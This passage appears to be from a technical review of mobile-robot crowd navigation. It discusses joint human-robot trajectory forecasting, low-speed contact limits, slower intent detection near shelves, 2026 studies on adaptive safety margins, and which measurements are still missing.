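The remedy that Trautman proposes is to forecast the robot and the people together. He starts with a separate probability distribution for each one's path, learned from recorded walks, and multiplies them all by a factor that makes close encounters unlikely:

p(ξ, y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ ψ · p(ξ) p(y₁) … p(yₙ)

ψ = product, over every pair and every time step, of [ 1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²) ]

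Here d is the distance between the two members of a pair and h sets how far the effect reaches. With α = 0.99, a pair in the same spot contributes a factor of 0.01, a pair at distance h contributes 0.4, and a pair at distance 3h hardly changes the result. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and follows its own part of it. For the three friends, that could be a combination in which they move closer together and the robot stays close to the shelf.

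Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everyone gives way to whatever the robot does, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, people and the robot both adjust their paths. If someone doesn't make room, observations of her movement gradually outweigh the expectation that she will, and the robot goes around her.

He tested this in a student cafeteria at Caltech during lunch, with a robot that had to cross 6 metres of floor at up to 0.3 metres a second. Signs warned the customers, but nobody told them how to behave. He stopped the robot himself if it came within a metre of a person or a wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision, and counted those runs as unsafe. One planner forecast each person separately, with several possible goals. Two others used the joint model, one with a single goal per person and one with several.

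The overall rates overstate the difference, because the planner without cooperation happened to run in denser crowds. Trautman also gives the counts by density, so the rates can be recalculated as if all three planners had run in the same mix of crowds.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, at the first planner's mix of densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, several goals | 126 | 63% | 63% |
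| Joint forecast, one goal | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint forecast, several goals | 108 | 19% | 32% |

After this correction, modelling cooperation still halves the rate of unsafe runs. The joint model with one goal also did better than separate forecasts with several goals, which supports the claim that cooperation matters more than the detail of each forecast. The corrected figures are rough because the joint model with several goals had only five runs in crowds above about 0.8 people per square metre, all of them unsafe. The results also depend on one person's judgement of when a collision was coming.

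The planner with separate forecasts often failed near the walls. It found no way through the middle of the room, moved along the edge, and couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid the wall. A robot that stays close to a shelf to keep farther from a shopper would need to steer more precisely than that.

Relying on cooperation is also riskier for a faster robot. The cafeteria robot moved at 0.3 metres per second, so it could stop almost instantly when someone didn't make room. A robot moving at 0.8 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.8 seconds to stop, but a shopper in the 3-metre aisle can reach it in 0.5 seconds.

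A robot can get through a crowd without needing anyone to move aside by joining people who are already going in its direction. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a planner that does this and compares it with others in simulations where pedestrians react to the robot and in simulations where they replay recorded walks and ignore it. With reacting pedestrians, the other planners usually succeeded too but took longer. With replayed pedestrians, the flow-following planner had a higher success rate and froze less. The method needs people moving in the robot's direction, so it doesn't help in an aisle where the only shopper is coming the other way.

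### Allowing contact at low speed

Paths also reopen if a low-impact touch counts as safe. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, measure the impact by

Ω = (1 + e) ‖v_R − v_H‖ / (1/m_R + 1/m_H) ≤ Ω_max

where v_R and v_H are the velocities of robot and person, m_R and m_H their masses, and e describes how much they bounce off each other. For a given robot and person, only their relative velocity matters.

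In the aisle, the robot and the shopper approach each other at 2 metres a second. If the robot stops, the relative speed falls to 1.2 and the impact falls by 40%. The remaining impact comes from her own walking. If the designer sets Ω_max high enough to accept a shopper walking into a stationary robot, the robot only has to be at rest by the time she can reach it. With braking of 1 metre a second squared and no allowance for reaction time, the certified times for the 3-metre aisle then give speed limits of 0.5 metres a second if she may take any heading, 0.7 for 45°, 1.0 for 30° and 1.9 for 15°. The robot can now pass her in every case, but the assumption about her headings affects how fast it may do so.

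Li and colleagues developed the idea of allowing safe impacts for robots that help people dress. A jacket's armhole is too small for a robot to pull it over an arm while staying clear of the arm. They compared two versions of one planner in a simulated reaching task and in dressing a real person. The version that allowed safe impacts was significantly more efficient than the one that had to avoid all contact, and no less safe.

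Li and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole period of operation, which is stronger than a limit on the risk at each step. Every plan must end with the robot at rest, so if the planner later finds no acceptable new plan, the robot can finish the old one and stay where it is. The proof assumes that a person's movement is fully determined by her position and the robot's. This assumption fits a person reaching for an object better than it fits a shopper who suddenly turns back. In the tests, Li and colleagues used narrower forecasts than the proof requires, because the theoretical ones were too wide for the robot to finish its task. The measured gain in efficiency is therefore better supported than the exact probability of safety.

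The formula for an impact limit treats the robot and the person as two points, so a bump that knocks a frail shopper off balance can pass the test. The limit also doesn't account for consent. A shopper hasn't agreed to be touched, unlike someone who has asked for help with her jacket.

### Tight corners slow down learning

Clutter also affects how soon the robot can find out that its forecast is wrong. For 1,010 starting positions across their simulated bookstore, Bajcsy and colleagues computed how soon a robot that expected a person to head for the door could go from even odds to 90% sure that its model was wrong.

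The result ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or from two to six observations. In the open space near the door, a person who wants to go elsewhere can walk directly away from it, which is strong evidence that she isn't heading for the door. In the lower right corner of the map, shelves let her move only left or up. Someone heading for the door would make the same moves, so each move is weak evidence of where she is going.

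In an aisle, a robot that relies on noticing surprises may notice them too late. A detection time of 0.9 seconds fits within the 1.0 second that the robot can certify in a 3-metre aisle for headings within 30°, but 2.72 seconds is longer than every certified time for that aisle, including the 1.9 seconds for 15°. Shelves leave the robot less room for error and delay the evidence that it has made a mistake. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore advise that robots stay more cautious around people in constrained spaces.

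The comparison is only illustrative because the two sets of numbers come from different layouts and the bookstore robot made an observation only once every 0.45 seconds. More frequent observations could shorten the wait, but the bookstore times are best cases, so real waits at that rate would usually be longer.

Shelves can also help the robot by limiting where people can go. A shopper at the end of a dead-end aisle can come out only one way, so the robot can wait beside the exit without knowing what she wants. Not knowing becomes a problem when the robot has to share the narrow part of the aisle with her.

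### Crowd tests that change the margin

Several studies from 2026 change how a robot sets its margin and measure the effects. In *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026) enlarge the margin according to the robot's recent forecast errors. They ran 300 simulations with this addition and 300 matching ones without it. Gonzales and colleagues adapt a buffer to the situation, and in their earlier crowd simulations they ran each version of the filter 100 times in each of five scenarios. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares a planner that adapts its conformal regions with GenSafeNav, an existing learned planner.

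| Study | Margin or planner | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Febbraro and colleagues | Without the addition | 10.0% | – |
| | Enlarged by recent errors | 1.33% | 0.68 s slower on average |
| Gonzales and colleagues | No buffer | 38.8% | 96.4% reached the goal |
| | Fixed buffer | 10.2% | 31.6% reached the goal |
| | Adaptive buffer | 3.0% | 84.8% reached the goal |
| *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation* | GenSafeNav | 2.72% | 17.51 s |
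| | Adaptive regions | 2.24% | 16.98 s |

Febbraro and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they tested both versions in the same situations. The number of runs with contact fell from 30 to 4, while the margin added about two-thirds of a second. However, the robot was avoiding a generic moving obstacle, so the test doesn't show how the margin would work with people who step aside or change their minds. In a separate crowd test by the same group, the robot intruded on people's personal space for 2.11% of the observed time when it treated them as pedestrians and 22.84% when it treated them as ordinary obstacles. A margin that prevents collisions can therefore still fall well short of what people want.

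In tests by Gonzales and colleagues, the fixed buffer led to more than three times as many collisions as the adaptive one, and the robot reached its goal much less often. A larger margin is thus not always safer in a crowd, possibly because a robot that can't get through spends longer among the people it is meant to avoid.

The gap between 2.72% and 2.24% is too small to be strong evidence by itself. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 16,000 simulated crossings with each planner. More usefully, the adaptive planner kept its advantage in a test from the same study in which some pedestrians sped up partway through a run.

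Caution can delay a robot far more in dense crowds than in sparse ones. In 300 trials reported in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, a planner that avoided people's predicted movements never collided. But it ran out of time in 7% of runs in sparse crowds and 59% in dense ones, where the forecasts covered most of the floor. A planner that considered only people's current positions succeeded in 78% of sparse runs and 18% of dense ones, and most of its failures in dense crowds were collisions.

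Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a robot by reinforcement learning and got the opposite balance. With up to 21 simulated pedestrians in a square of 3 by 3 metres, the robot reached its goal in more than 99% of runs and froze much less often than planners based on explicit geometric rules, but it finished only 86% of runs without a collision. The simulated crowd reached more than two people per square metre, over twice the highest density in the Caltech cafeteria. Human operators steering the robot there by remote control already found it extremely difficult above 0.8 people per square metre.

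### The measurements that are missing

None of these results comes from varying a passage's width while keeping the people the same, so they can't confirm the steep effect of width in the aisle example. They also can't be used to estimate how often contact would happen, because the certified times show only when it becomes possible. To turn those times into probabilities, researchers would have to record how far shoppers move sideways within half a second, one second and two seconds while a robot passes them, in aisles of several widths. A planner test in the same aisles could then vary the allowed headings, with some shoppers watching the robot and others looking at their phones.

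Such a test should record more than the closest distance, because the robot's speed matters too. A robot that brakes at 1 metre a second squared needs 0.32 metres to stop from 0.8 metres a second and 1.1 metres from 1.5. With half a metre of clear floor ahead and no room to turn, the slower one is safe and the faster one isn't. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains networks to estimate how much must be subtracted from the present margin g to get V, the smallest margin still to come:

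V(x) = g(x) − r(x), with r(x) ≥ 0

In simulations and on real ground and flying robots, planners and filters that used V avoided collisions better than those based on geometry, especially around moving obstacles. Reporting the smallest V in each run would show how close the robot came to having no way to avoid a collision. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* partly does this by recording the smallest projected time to collision as well as distance. Its volunteers also reported how comfortable they felt.

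Delay needs the same care, because an average over successful runs leaves out the runs in which the robot froze. Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to cross a crowd and succeeds in 41% of runs, taking 20 seconds each time. Its average is 20 seconds if only the successes count, and almost 44 seconds if every failure counts as 60. The cafeteria experiment had this problem. The planner with separate forecasts looked quick in the 40 runs where Trautman timed it, but it had finished mainly when the customers happened to leave an opening down the middle.
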